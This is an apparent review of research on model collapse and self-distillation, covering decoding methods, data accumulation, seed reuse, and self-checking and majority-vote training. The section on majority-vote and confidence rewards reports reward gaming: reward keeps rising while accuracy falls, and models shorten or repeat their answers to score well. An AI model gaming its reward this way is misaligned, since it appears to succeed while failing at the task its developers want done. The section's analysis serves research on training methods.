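In *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025) tested how much the decoding method matters. They fine-tuned two small models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2, on Wikipedia text, then replaced the data with model-written continuations nine times. Human text scores 89 on the diversity measure in the table, which falls when a text repeats its own sequences of two to four words.

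| Decoding method | GPT-2 perplexity, first and last model | SmolLM2 perplexity | GPT-2 diversity | SmolLM2 diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29 → 83 | 13 → 90 | 1 → 1 | 7 → 3 |
| Beam of five | 29 → 78 | 13 → 89 | 17 → 11 | 7 → 3 |
| Nucleus sampling, 95% | 29 → 49 | 13 → 22 | 92 → 87 | 87 → 47 |
| Sampling from the top 50 tokens | 29 → 48 | 13 → 19 | 85 → 70 | 83 → 57 |
| Sampling at temperature 0.9 | 29 → 45 | 13 → 24 | 88 → 25 | 83 → 24 |
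| Unmodified sampling | 29 → 59 | 13 → 15 | 95 → 100 | 91 → 92 |

Greedy decoding and beam search caused by far the largest increases in perplexity, so Shumailov and colleagues' use of beam search probably made their results more severe. But beam-search text was already very repetitive before the loop began, because the task was to continue an article freely. A translation has to follow its source sentence, which leaves less room for repetition, so these increases are a poor guide to translation.

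Diversity fell by about 70% in both models even though a temperature of 0.9 is only slightly below 1, probably because the effect compounds with each round. If each model learned its training distribution exactly, nine rounds at 0.9 would be equivalent to one round at a temperature of 0.9⁹, or about 0.39.

With unmodified sampling, both models' texts remained varied, but GPT-2's became incoherent. On a 100-point measure of similarity to human text, GPT-2's score fell from 90 to 7, while SmolLM2's fell only from 91 to 84. Sampling without truncation preserves unlikely mistakes as well as unlikely good phrases, so incoherent text can still score high on diversity.

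### Which kinds of text lose most variety

Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*, ran six rounds with replacement on three tasks, each allowing more freedom than the last: summarising news, completing scientific abstracts and writing stories from a prompt. Each round fine-tuned a new copy of OPT-350M. The table shows the number of distinct three-word sequences as a share of all three-word sequences in the text. All three tasks used nucleus sampling, but with different settings.

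| Task | Nucleus threshold and temperature | Human text | Round one | Round six | Fall from round one to six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.1 and 0.3 | 81.1% | 68.5% | 49.2% | 28% |
| Scientific abstracts | 0.5 and 0.5 | 75.0% | 48.3% | 29.5% | 39% |
| Stories | 0.9 and 0.7 | 70.6% | 44.2% | 38.6% | 13% |

Guo and colleagues conclude that variety declines most and fastest in creative tasks. These figures don't support that, since stories lost the least after round one. Other measures in the same results fit the conclusion better. Variety of sentence structure fell by 54% for stories and 50% for news summaries, but rose by 8% for abstracts. The ratio of different words to total words ended 73% below the human level for stories, 50% below for summaries and 45% below for abstracts. Variety of meaning hardly changed in any task.

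The decoding settings make the tasks even harder to compare. A nucleus threshold of 0.1 keeps only the most probable token whenever that token has a probability of at least 10%, which it usually does. Decoding in the news loop was therefore close to greedy, while the story loop allowed much more randomness. The large loss in news summaries may have come from these settings, and a fair test of the claim would use the same settings for all three tasks.

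Repeated rounds of training can exaggerate a common pattern, as the abstracts show. Abstracts in computational linguistics often end with a link to code or data. After a few rounds, the model was adding several such links in a row, and one abstract about a translation system contained more links than description.

Guo and colleagues tried two remedies, both on stories only. In the first, they used a classifier to score each story for grammatical acceptability and discarded the worst 20%. This made variety fall considerably faster, probably because unusual writing tends to score badly. Filtering can therefore remove errors and still speed up the loss of variety. In the second, they added human stories that no earlier model had been trained on, about one for every four model-written stories. This slowed the decline in variety only slightly.

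### Accumulating data

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared replacement with accumulation by training small language models from scratch on short children's stories. They define collapse as error that keeps getting notably worse from round to round. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so this experiment contained no human text, but those stories serve as the real data. The table shows the models' cross-entropy loss on held-out original stories, where lower is better.

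| Model and sampling temperature | First model | Fourth model, accumulation | Fourth model, replacement | Tenth model, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (9 million parameters), 1.0 | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| GPT-2 (9 million parameters), 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Llama 2 (126 million parameters), 1.0 | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | – |

Replacement raised the loss every time, especially at the low temperature, while accumulation lowered it slightly. The larger training set under accumulation doesn't explain the difference. When the researchers replaced the originals with as much model-written text as there was accumulated data, the fourth GPT-2 still had a loss of 2.18.

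Accumulation avoided damage here, but training repeatedly on the original stories worked better. On a fifth of the dataset, the first model had a loss of 2.56. Adding three rounds of model-written stories reduced it to 2.28, while training three times on the originals alone reduced it to 1.99. In its review of earlier work, the 2025 paper *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* likewise credits Kazdan and colleagues with finding that accumulation leads to a worse final model than training only on real data.

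For linear regression, Gerstgrasser and colleagues derived how the error grows. Each model labels the same inputs for the next one, and every label contains fresh random noise. If the first model's error is e, the error of the nth model is:

- Replacement: e × n
- Replacement with a dataset that grows each round: e × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n)
- Accumulation: e × (1 + 1/4 + … + 1/n²)

For the tenth model, these formulas give 10e, 2.9e and 1.5e. The accumulation error never exceeds 1.64e, however many rounds follow, because the ith batch of labels makes up only 1/i of the data when it arrives. This scales the effect of the batch's noise on the fitted coefficients by 1/i, so the batch adds e/i² to the squared error.

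This result depends on the noise being random and averaging zero. If every model shifted its labels in the same direction by an amount b, the shifts would add up. By the tenth model, the total would be b × (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10), or about 1.9b, and it would keep growing without limit, though more and more slowly. Replacing the data each round would give 9b. Beam search resembles this kind of consistent shift because it favours the most probable text in every round. Gerstgrasser and colleagues used only random sampling and left deterministic decoding for future work.

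Some evidence suggests that biased sampling makes accumulation less safe. *Mitigating Model Collapse through Dreaming Learning* (2026) describes an accumulation test with a small language model of an older type. The loss hardly rose from round to round at a sampling temperature of 1, but it rose about 90 times as fast at 0.7. GPT-2 showed no such harm at a temperature of 0.3, but that loop had only three rounds of model-written text. In Taori and Hashimoto's loop, repetition under beam search more than doubled despite accumulation and new human text every round.

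### The dispute over mixing in real data

Much of the disagreement about accumulation comes from different standards of success. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) proved for linear regression that even 1% synthetic data can stop a growing dataset from improving a model beyond a certain point. With plentiful data, the remaining error is proportional to the square of the synthetic share, as in the analysis by Li and Zou, so it is 2,500 times smaller with 1% synthetic data than with 50%. Dohmatob and colleagues call both cases strong model collapse because adding more data in the same proportions can't remove the error. This result is compatible with the bound for accumulation, since a bounded error can still be larger than the error from real data alone.

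Schaeffer and colleagues describe a result that two groups interpreted differently. An image generator's error doubled over five rounds and then levelled off. The researchers who ran the experiment called this collapse because the error had increased, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw it as evidence against collapse because the increase had stopped. Schaeffer is an author of both this position paper and Gerstgrasser's accumulation study, so the two papers don't provide independent support for accumulation.

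*When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulation can prevent collapse even as the real share of the data approaches zero, under standard statistical assumptions and with enough samples per round. It also constructs cases where those assumptions fail and models collapse arbitrarily quickly. These cases are artificial because tiny changes in a model's parameters produce huge changes in its output.

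The type of synthetic text matters. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), a large study with a single round of training, reports that mixing rephrased web text with natural text caused no loss of performance at foreseeable scales. Mixing in newly generated, textbook-style text often made models worse, in patterns similar to those described in model-collapse theory. A single round can't show how errors accumulate, but rephrasing probably introduces fewer model errors because it keeps much of the human content.

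Drayson and colleagues questioned whether accumulating data across rounds helps when the amount of training data is limited. They mixed human text with model-written text and found that using outputs from several earlier rounds had almost the same effect as using outputs from the latest round alone. The proportion of human text probably matters more than the age of the model-written text.

In the same experiments, models trained repeatedly on equal amounts of human and model-written text still degraded. Drayson and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to recognise machine-written text and used it to draw human-looking examples more often. This reduced the final model's perplexity by 26% for GPT-2 with unmodified sampling and by 1% to 5% in three other set-ups. The models also did better than ones trained on the human text alone. However, the method drew 50% more examples than the mixed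 dataset contained, so some of the gain may come from longer training.

Keeping real data also requires having enough of it. *Position* (2026), a position paper on low-resource communities, objects that remedies based on collecting more data will help only communities that can afford them. Low-resource communities also have the most reason to try self-training.

### Sampling details that narrow the output

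Training on fair samples leaves a model unchanged on average, so a loop that uses sampling should in theory stay stable apart from slow random drift. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque, 2026) examines why such loops often don't. The researchers had Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, answer 3,000 questions and trained it on its own answers for five rounds. The standard version used nucleus sampling at 95% and trained on each answer twice. They tracked entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability.

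| Sampling | Passes over each answer | Entropy kept per round |
|---|---|---|
| Nucleus | Two | 80% |
| Unmodified | Two | 86% |
| Nucleus | One | 94% |
| Unmodified | One | 100% |

The last row matches the zero-gradient derivation, though it comes from a single run. The derivation does not apply to a second pass, because the first pass has already raised the answer's probability, so the answer is no longer a fair sample from the current model. Training twice on half the answers took the same number of steps as training once on all of them, but kept only 88%. Repetition itself is therefore harmful, separately from the amount of training.

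Truncation gets stronger over repeated rounds of training. Nucleus sampling at 95% always picks the top token when that token's probability is at least 0.95. This was true of 73% of tokens at the start and 90% after five rounds.

The standard loop barely changed accuracy on a separate multiple-choice test (57.3% to 56.7%), but accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.0% among the fifth of answers the model was most confident about. Sumit and colleagues prevented the narrowing by replacing half of each round's answers with correct reference answers, but entropy then rose by 31% per round and the model became underconfident.

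Mistakenly reusing the same random numbers across texts can cause much faster damage. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) examined vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. To choose a token, vLLM draws one random number for each token in the vocabulary and picks the token with the highest ratio of probability to random number. Developers often set a seed, a number that makes random draws reproducible. If they set one seed for a whole batch, every text in it gets the same random numbers, so a token with a very small number at the third position appears there in many unrelated texts. Fine-tuning on these texts then makes that token more probable, and reusing the seed in the next round favours it again.

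With one reused seed, the share of StableLM-2-1.6B's four-word sequences that were distinct fell from 98% to 15% in three rounds of replacement. With a new shared seed each round, it fell only to 95%, and with a separate seed for each text, it stayed above 99%. In four loops with reused seeds, a single phrase ended up in at least 99% of the outputs.

Liu and Han found signs of the same problem in data released with a peer-reviewed study of model collapse, so some published reports of rapid collapse may partly reflect this mistake. But fixing the mistake doesn't make repeated training safe. Of eight models with separate seeds, five changed slowly and three became incoherent within three rounds, even though their diversity scores stayed high. Beam search uses no random draws, but it can also favour the same phrases across many texts and in every round, which may be one reason models trained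 on its outputs degrade so quickly.

### Why translation models improved over three rounds

In translation, He and colleagues used beam search for three rounds and still gained about six BLEU points. Their result looks so different partly because they measured BLEU, while most researchers who ran the loops above measured variety or perplexity on human text. Kim and Rush's student gained BLEU points while its perplexity nearly tripled, a larger relative increase than Shumailov and colleagues reported, so a model can improve by one measure and collapse by another. He and colleagues reported neither perplexity nor variety, and their model's outputs may have become less varied too.

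They also ended every round by training on 100,000 human translations. Suppose each round of training on model outputs adds one unit of some error, and this final stage then removes half of the total. The error is 0.5 units after one round, 0.75 after two and 0.88 after three, and it never exceeds 1. Without the final stage, it would grow by one unit every round. The final stage is less effective at correcting errors in rare constructions. If it removes only 5% of such an error each round, the error can grow to 19 units before levelling off.

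The task probably helped as well, because a translation has to match its source and He and colleagues supplied millions of human-written source sentences. A model that continues an article, by contrast, can easily drift towards repetitive text. Having to match a source gives only limited protection, since news summaries also have to do so and still became much less varied. Repeated training on translation without human-written target sentences can also fail in later rounds, as it did for Llama 3.1 8B on Malayalam.

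He and colleagues stopped after three rounds, when the gains were shrinking. The second and third rounds together added less than the first. None of these studies ran the same translation loop with and without a final stage of training on real data while measuring both BLEU and variety, so it is unclear how much each of these differences contributed.

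## Large language models trained on their own unchecked outputs

Most recent experiments with large language models generate training outputs by sampling instead of beam search. Sampling lets developers control how the training texts differ from the model's normal output. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even, while truncation removes unlikely tokens. These settings matter because training a model on samples drawn from its unaltered probabilities leaves it unchanged on average.

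The results are mixed. In one study, models became much better at programming after training on a single unchecked solution per problem. In another, training on unchecked solutions made a model slightly worse at programming, but training improved it when the model checked the solutions first.

### Simple self-distillation

In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues at Apple (2026) had each model write one solution to each of about 10,000 competitive programming problems. They discarded only empty answers and one-line stubs, ran none of the programs, and fine-tuned each model on its own remaining solutions with the usual cross-entropy loss. They used no human-written solutions.

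The models were tested on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming problems from early 2025. The table shows how often a single attempt solved a problem, and how often at least one of five attempts did. "Thinking" models write out long reasoning before they answer.

| Model | One attempt, before | One attempt, after | Five attempts, before | Five attempts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 42.4% | 55.3% | 53.5% | 71.6% |
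| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 34.0% | 41.5% | 41.0% | 56.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 69.1% | 74.4% | 86.1% | 88.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.7% | 16.2% | 23.0% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 54.5% | 57.8% | 67.5% | 71.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 66.1% | 68.2% | 76.7% | 80.2% |

Qwen3-30B-Instruct improved by 6.5 points on easy problems and 15.3 on hard ones. Extra attempts became more useful for the four Qwen models, which would not have happened if training had only made their most likely answers more likely. For Llama and GPT-OSS, however, the gain was smaller with five attempts than with one. On an older set of 374 problems, Qwen3-30B-Instruct rose from 45.8% to 54.3% with one attempt, while Llama and Qwen3-30B-Thinking each gained only 0.8 points.

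The smaller gains in the table are less certain. Each problem is worth about 0.8 points, so Qwen3-30B-Thinking's gain of 2.1 points is roughly three problems. The GPT-OSS figures are inconsistent. Its overall score rose by 5.3 points, but its scores on easy, medium and hard problems changed by +3.3, −0.8 and +1.7, and an average can't rise by more than the largest rise among its parts. The researchers also tested GPT-OSS with truncation after training but not before, which may explain some of its improvement.

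Zhang and colleagues found that the trained Qwen models outscored the original models at every temperature they tested. The original Qwen3-30B-Instruct scored between 41.3% and 43.5%, and the trained version beat its best score by 11.8 points. For the other three Qwen models, the advantage was 5.8, 2.2 and 1.1 points. The researchers also explored training settings on LiveCodeBench v6 itself, which may have made the trained models' scores somewhat too high.

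Training only on programming lowered the smaller models' scores on some other tests. Qwen3-4B-Instruct fell from 47.5% to 31.7% on a test of writing shell commands. Llama fell from 4.7% to 0.3% on a mathematics contest because it often wrote a block of code instead of a number as its answer. The two 30B models stayed within about two points of their original scores on tests of mathematics, other programming tasks and general knowledge.

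### How temperature and truncation change the model

Zhang and colleagues explain the gains by distinguishing "locks", positions in a program where only one token is right, from "forks", where several are good. A condition that has to compare a variable with a particular value contains a lock, while the start of a function that could use either a loop or recursion is a fork. A low temperature avoids mistakes at locks but makes the model try fewer approaches at forks. A high temperature does the opposite, so any single setting is a compromise.

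For the Qwen3 instruct models, the researchers sampled training solutions at a temperature of 1.6. They then kept the 20 most probable tokens, and of those only the smallest set holding at least 80% of the probability. The table applies these settings to two invented positions, each with four bad tokens.

| Position | Original probabilities | At temperature 1.6 | Training target after truncation |
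|---|---|---|---|
| Lock | 96% right, four bad tokens at 1% each | 81% right, four at 5% | 100% right |
| Fork | 40%, 30% and 26% for good tokens, four bad tokens at 1% each | 33%, 28% and 25%, four at 3% | 38%, 32% and 29% |

At the lock, the right token alone has more than 80% of the probability, so truncation removes everything else. At the fork, all three good tokens are needed to reach 80%, so all three remain, with slightly more even probabilities than before. The same settings therefore remove bad tokens at both positions while leaving more than one choice at the fork.

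The loss at one position can be written as

L = −log K + (1 − T) × H + T × KL(q ‖ p_T) + constant

T is the sampling temperature, and K is the total probability that the model being trained gives to the tokens that survived truncation. H is the Rényi entropy of order 1/T, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability among those tokens. KL measures the difference between the training target q and p_T, the model's probabilities for the surviving tokens at temperature T. It is zero when the two are identical.

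The first term falls as the model moves probability away from the removed tokens. At the lock in the table, only one token survives, so H and KL are both zero and only the first term matters. It starts at −log 0.96 = 0.04 and approaches zero as the removed tokens lose probability. At the fork, T = 1.6 multiplies H by −0.6, so spreading probability more evenly lowers the loss. The KL term limits this spreading, and the two balance when the model's probabilities match the training target. Without truncation and at T = 1, K is always 1, the second term is zero and the third is already at its minimum. The gradient is then zero, as it is for any fair sample.

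The researchers also built a simulation in which success requires good choices at the start and at one fork, then the right token at each of three locks. Training raised the probability of the right token at each lock from 75% to 94.8%. With plain sampling, the chance of passing all three locks rose from 42% to 85%. The best temperature rose from 0.64 to 2.09, because the model could explore more at the fork with less risk of failing at a lock. Qwen3-30B-Instruct changed in a similar way. After training, it put more probability on its leading tokens overall, but raising the temperature spread its choices among them more widely than before.

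Under this explanation, training may not be necessary. A model that fitted its targets perfectly would behave like the original with the training settings applied first and the evaluation settings second. Software could apply both sets of settings to the original model's probabilities without changing the model. Zhang and colleagues argue that no single temperature and truncation rule can match the trained model at both locks and forks, but they didn't test this two-step procedure.

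### Training on mostly unusable samples

To test whether the gains depended on good solutions, Zhang and colleagues sampled from Qwen3-30B-Instruct at a temperature of 2.0 without truncation. About 62% of the outputs contained no extractable code. Many began sensibly and then turned into a jumble of languages. The loss at the end of training was 11.29. If that is the usual average per token, the model typically gave the next token in these texts a probability of about 1 in 80,000.

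The trained model still solved 48.1% of problems with one attempt and 64.0% with five, up from 42.4% and 53.5%. The 48.1% is the best of 100 combinations of training checkpoint and evaluation temperature, so it exaggerates the typical gain. However, 62 of the 100 combinations beat the original model, and the good ones were next to each other, so luck is an unlikely explanation. Scores fell below the original model's at an evaluation temperature of 1.3.

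Correct solutions therefore can't be the main source of this gain, though they may still help. The standard settings reached 55.3% and probably produced far more correct programs, but they also removed unlikely tokens, so the comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed. Training a version only on correct samples would have helped separate the two. In a related experiment on eigenvalues, Feng and colleagues had found that a model trained on its own greedy answers got worse even when a checker had approved every one.

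The loss formula does not fully explain the stress test either. Without truncation, a perfectly trained model would behave like the original at a temperature equal to the product of the training and evaluation temperatures. Training at 1.5 and evaluating at 0.8 should match running the original at 1.2. In separate, shorter runs without truncation, this product accounted for about three quarters of the variation in scores, and scores peaked when it was near 1.2. But changing the original model's temperature never raised its score above 43.5% in the tests described earlier. The remaining gain may come from imperfect fitting, or from the looser truncation used to evaluate this model.

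### Letting the model check its own solutions

Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, also started with questions that had no answers attached. They used 53,125 in mathematics, 26,041 in science and 9,168 in programming. Their method has the model judge its own solutions before training:

1. The model samples eight solutions to each question.
2. It guesses the question from each solution alone and compares its guess with the real question.
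3. It looks for factual, arithmetic and logical errors.
4. It judges whether the solution fully answers the question.
5. It repeats each of these three checks five times and accepts a solution only if every verdict is positive.
6. It trains on the first accepted solution to each question.

The table shows single-attempt scores for Qwen3-4B. The researchers also trained a version on solutions that had not gone through the checks.

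| Test | Original | Trained without checks | Trained with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 59.3 | 62.3 | 69.3 |
| HMMT 2025 (mathematics) | 39.3 | 41.0 | 46.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 50.8 | 56.1 | 60.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (mixed subjects) | 8.5 | 9.7 | 10.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | 45.1 | 43.0 | 49.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 37.5 | 36.4 | 41.9 |

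Training on checked solutions raised scores by an average of 8.4 points in mathematics, 5.6 in science and 4.2 in programming. The figures in the paper's abstract, 16.7, 11.1 and 8.3, are the sums of the gains on the two tests in each subject. Training on unchecked solutions lowered scores by one or two points in programming but raised them on all four mathematics and science tests.

In mathematics, asking five times whether a solution was correct gave an average gain of 4.9 points, compared with 8.4 for the three-part check. Training on every accepted solution instead of one per question also reduced the gain to 4.9. Lee and Liang suggest that the extra solutions were repetitive, or gave too much weight to questions with many accepted answers.

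The benefit of stricter checking was uneven. With eight solutions per question, the AIME score was 62.3 without checking, 61.0 when the model repeated each check three times and 69.3 when it repeated each check five times. In science, the version with the best validation scores gained 2.3 points on the final tests, compared with 3.3 from unchecked training. The size of the advantage is therefore uncertain, but the checks chosen for the main results improved the average in all three subjects and at all three model sizes. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, gained 3.2 points in mathematics, 4.4 in science and 2.1 in programming. The 8-billion-parameter model gained 4.6, 2.7 and 5.0 points respectively.

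These checks use no information from outside the model. They can still help if judging a solution is easier than writing one, so that correct solutions pass more often than wrong ones. Lee and Liang don't report how many accepted solutions were correct, so part of the gain could come from removing solutions that were incomplete or off-topic.

The model can also apply the same checks when answering test questions. This raised the 4B model's AIME score to 68.0 but needed up to 168 model calls per problem. The trained model scored 69.3 with one call.

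### Why unchecked solutions helped in one study and hurt in the other

The two studies disagree only about programming. Their settings had little in common, but neither study varied one factor at a time to find the cause. The closest match to Lee and Liang's model in Zhang and colleagues' study is probably Qwen3-4B-Thinking, because both models write out their reasoning.

| | Zhang et al., Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Zhang et al., Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Lee and Liang, Qwen3-4B without checks |
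|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling temperature | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Probability kept by truncation | 80% | 95% | 95% |
| Peak learning rate | 0.000005 | 0.000005 | 0.00002 |
| Training steps × batch size | 80,000 | 9,600 | 256,000 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 34.0 → 41.5 | 54.5 → 57.8 | 37.5 → 36.4 |

Temperature is one possible cause. At 0.8, the second term of the loss changes sign, so training makes the model favour its leading option at a fork. The fork in the earlier example would have targets of about 44%, 31% and 26%, compared with 38%, 32% and 29% at a temperature of 1.6. But a low temperature does not always cause harm. Zhang and colleagues also used 0.8 for Llama, which gained 3.5 points when given one attempt but only one point when given five.

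The amount of training differed even more. If each training sequence held one solution, the Thinking model made about one pass over its data, while Lee and Liang's model made about 28 passes at four times the learning rate. Sumit and colleagues found that even a second pass over self-generated answers made a model's output less varied. But repetition can't be the whole explanation, because Lee and Liang saw an improvement when they trained on checked solutions with the same settings.

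The evaluations also differed. Zhang and colleagues evaluated their Qwen models at a higher temperature after training than before, and the two papers' versions of LiveCodeBench v6 cover overlapping but different months. The results differ greatly for the Instruct model but less for the Thinking model, with a gain of 3.3 points in one paper and a loss of 1.1 in the other. A useful test would train one model on the same questions at both temperatures, with and without checks, for the same number of steps.

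### An independent test on software repair

Light, Cui and colleagues (2026) also tested simple self-distillation, as a comparison for their own method, in *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*. It raised Qwen3.5-4B's success rate from 44.2% to 47.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which the model must repair faults in real software by reading files, editing them and running commands.

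GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that rewards successful attempts, reached 48.0%. The researchers' method reached 49.2% by training the model only on its written reflections about its attempts. They used reflections on both failed and successful attempts and didn't check whether the explanations were right. Progress levelled off after about 20 updates, and they suspect the reflections had become repetitive.

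This only weakly supports the locks-and-forks explanation. Light and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1 without truncation, so the loss formula predicts no change on average. A single run on 500 tasks has a standard error of about two points, so the 2.8-point gain may be partly due to chance. They had also chosen training tasks that the original model solved only some of the time, so test results influenced which tasks were used, even though they did not filter the attempts by success.

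### Reports that self-distillation weakens reasoning

Several papers from 2026 report that self-distillation harms reasoning, but they mostly study a different method, on-policy self-distillation. In this method, the model answers a question, and a copy of the model processes the same answer with extra information, such as a correct solution or an error message. The model then trains to match the copy's probabilities for each token.

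Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, found that an influential study of self-distillation had tested its programming models on the same problems used to train them. Scores on those problems had risen by 18 to 23 points. When Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues separated the training and test problems, self-distillation lowered three models' scores on new problems by 2.5, 0.5 and 9.9 points, while GRPO raised them by 3.7, 4.9 and 2.6. Self-distillation also reduced the variety of solutions that Qwen3-14B wrote. In another test, training Qwen3-8B on chemistry questions lowered its average score in four other areas by 16.6 points.

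Adhinarta and colleagues cite a possible reason from earlier work, which is that a copy of the model that is given the answer has little need to write words such as "wait" or "perhaps". Training the model to match the copy's probabilities can therefore make the model less likely to notice and correct its mistakes, and can make its reasoning too short.

Shorter reasoning doesn't explain every failure. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Thinking fell from 75.4% to 65.8% while its answers grew from 22,800 to 43,400 tokens. Two other models gained about 1.4 points at their usual temperatures but lost 0.4 and 1.5 points at a temperature of 1, so a small gain at one temperature is poor evidence of better reasoning.

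The correct solution may also matter less than it seems. Adhinarta and colleagues found that, in mathematics, showing the copy the correct solution barely changed the copy's probabilities. *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information* (2026) reports that the method worked with unverified and even incorrect solutions from an expert model. However, the expert had solved each of those problems at least once, so its wrong solutions were probably nearly correct. The tests also covered only mathematics and 4-billion-parameter Qwen models.

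In simple self-distillation, no copy of the model is given an answer, so these failures don't apply to it directly. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, training Qwen3-4B-Thinking on programming did not noticeably weaken its mathematical reasoning. Its scores on two mathematics contests changed by −0.7 and +1.0 points.

### Rewarding majority votes and confidence

Reinforcement learning can also reward a model for matching the majority vote among its own answers, instead of a known correct answer. The reward is highest when all of the model's answers to a question agree, whether or not they are right.

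In their 2026 study of this approach, He and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, training with majority votes improved the model about as much as training with correct answers. Then its accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. Even the most stable combination of settings failed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes over the problems.

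Rewards based on confidence failed in other ways. Rewarding the total probability of an answer led to very short answers, because each extra token lowers that probability. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a ten-token answer has a probability of 35% and a hundred-token answer about 0.003%. Rewards that averaged certainty over all tokens led to repetition, since repeated text is easy to predict. Majority voting worked for longer than these rewards did, probably because it compares only final answers.

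Over 600 steps, the model remained stable when trained on 32 or 128 problems but failed with 512 or more. He and colleagues suggest that a small set changes the model's behaviour only locally. In one test with 32 problems, nearly all the majority answers used as targets were wrong, yet the model improved on two mathematics contests. The model in the stress test of simple self-distillation had also improved despite wrong targets. The safest use may therefore be brief training on a small set of questions that the model has to answer anyway.

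Rewards based on a model's checks of its own answers kept working longer than rewards based on its confidence. In tests by He and colleagues, models combined numbers to reach a target, a puzzle that is much easier to check than to solve. The checks became less accurate around step 200 and then recovered, while the model kept getting better at the puzzles. A version trained to follow instructions rose from just over 60% to more than 80%. The base model succeeded with only one of two wordings of the checking prompt, so this method also depends on how well the model can judge its own answers.

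Simple self-distillation has had fewer chances to fail in these ways because it uses one round of fixed samples, does not reward agreement, and uses a high temperature, which preserves several options. Zhang and colleagues did not repeat it with the improved model as the new generator. Repeated rounds of training on nucleus samples narrowed the output of another small Qwen model, so a second or third round might undo some of the gain.

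### Summaries and other open-ended writing

These experiments cover programming, mathematics, science questions, puzzles, tool use and software repair, where a test or a known answer can usually show whether the model succeeded. None of them measures the effect on summarisation or other open-ended writing.

The distinction between locks and forks may not carry over well from code to summaries. In a summary, the name of a town is a lock and the choice of opening is a fork. But truncation depends only on probabilities, so it can keep several wrong options as easily as several good ones. If an article doesn't give a victim's age and the model assigns five ages about the same probability, all five can survive truncation, and training may then make the model more likely to state an age. If the model assigns a high probability to one wrong age, training will raise that probability further. In programming,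 a developer can draw several solutions and run tests to find one that works, so preserving variety is useful even when most attempts fail. The reader of a summary usually sees only one version and may have no quick way to check it.
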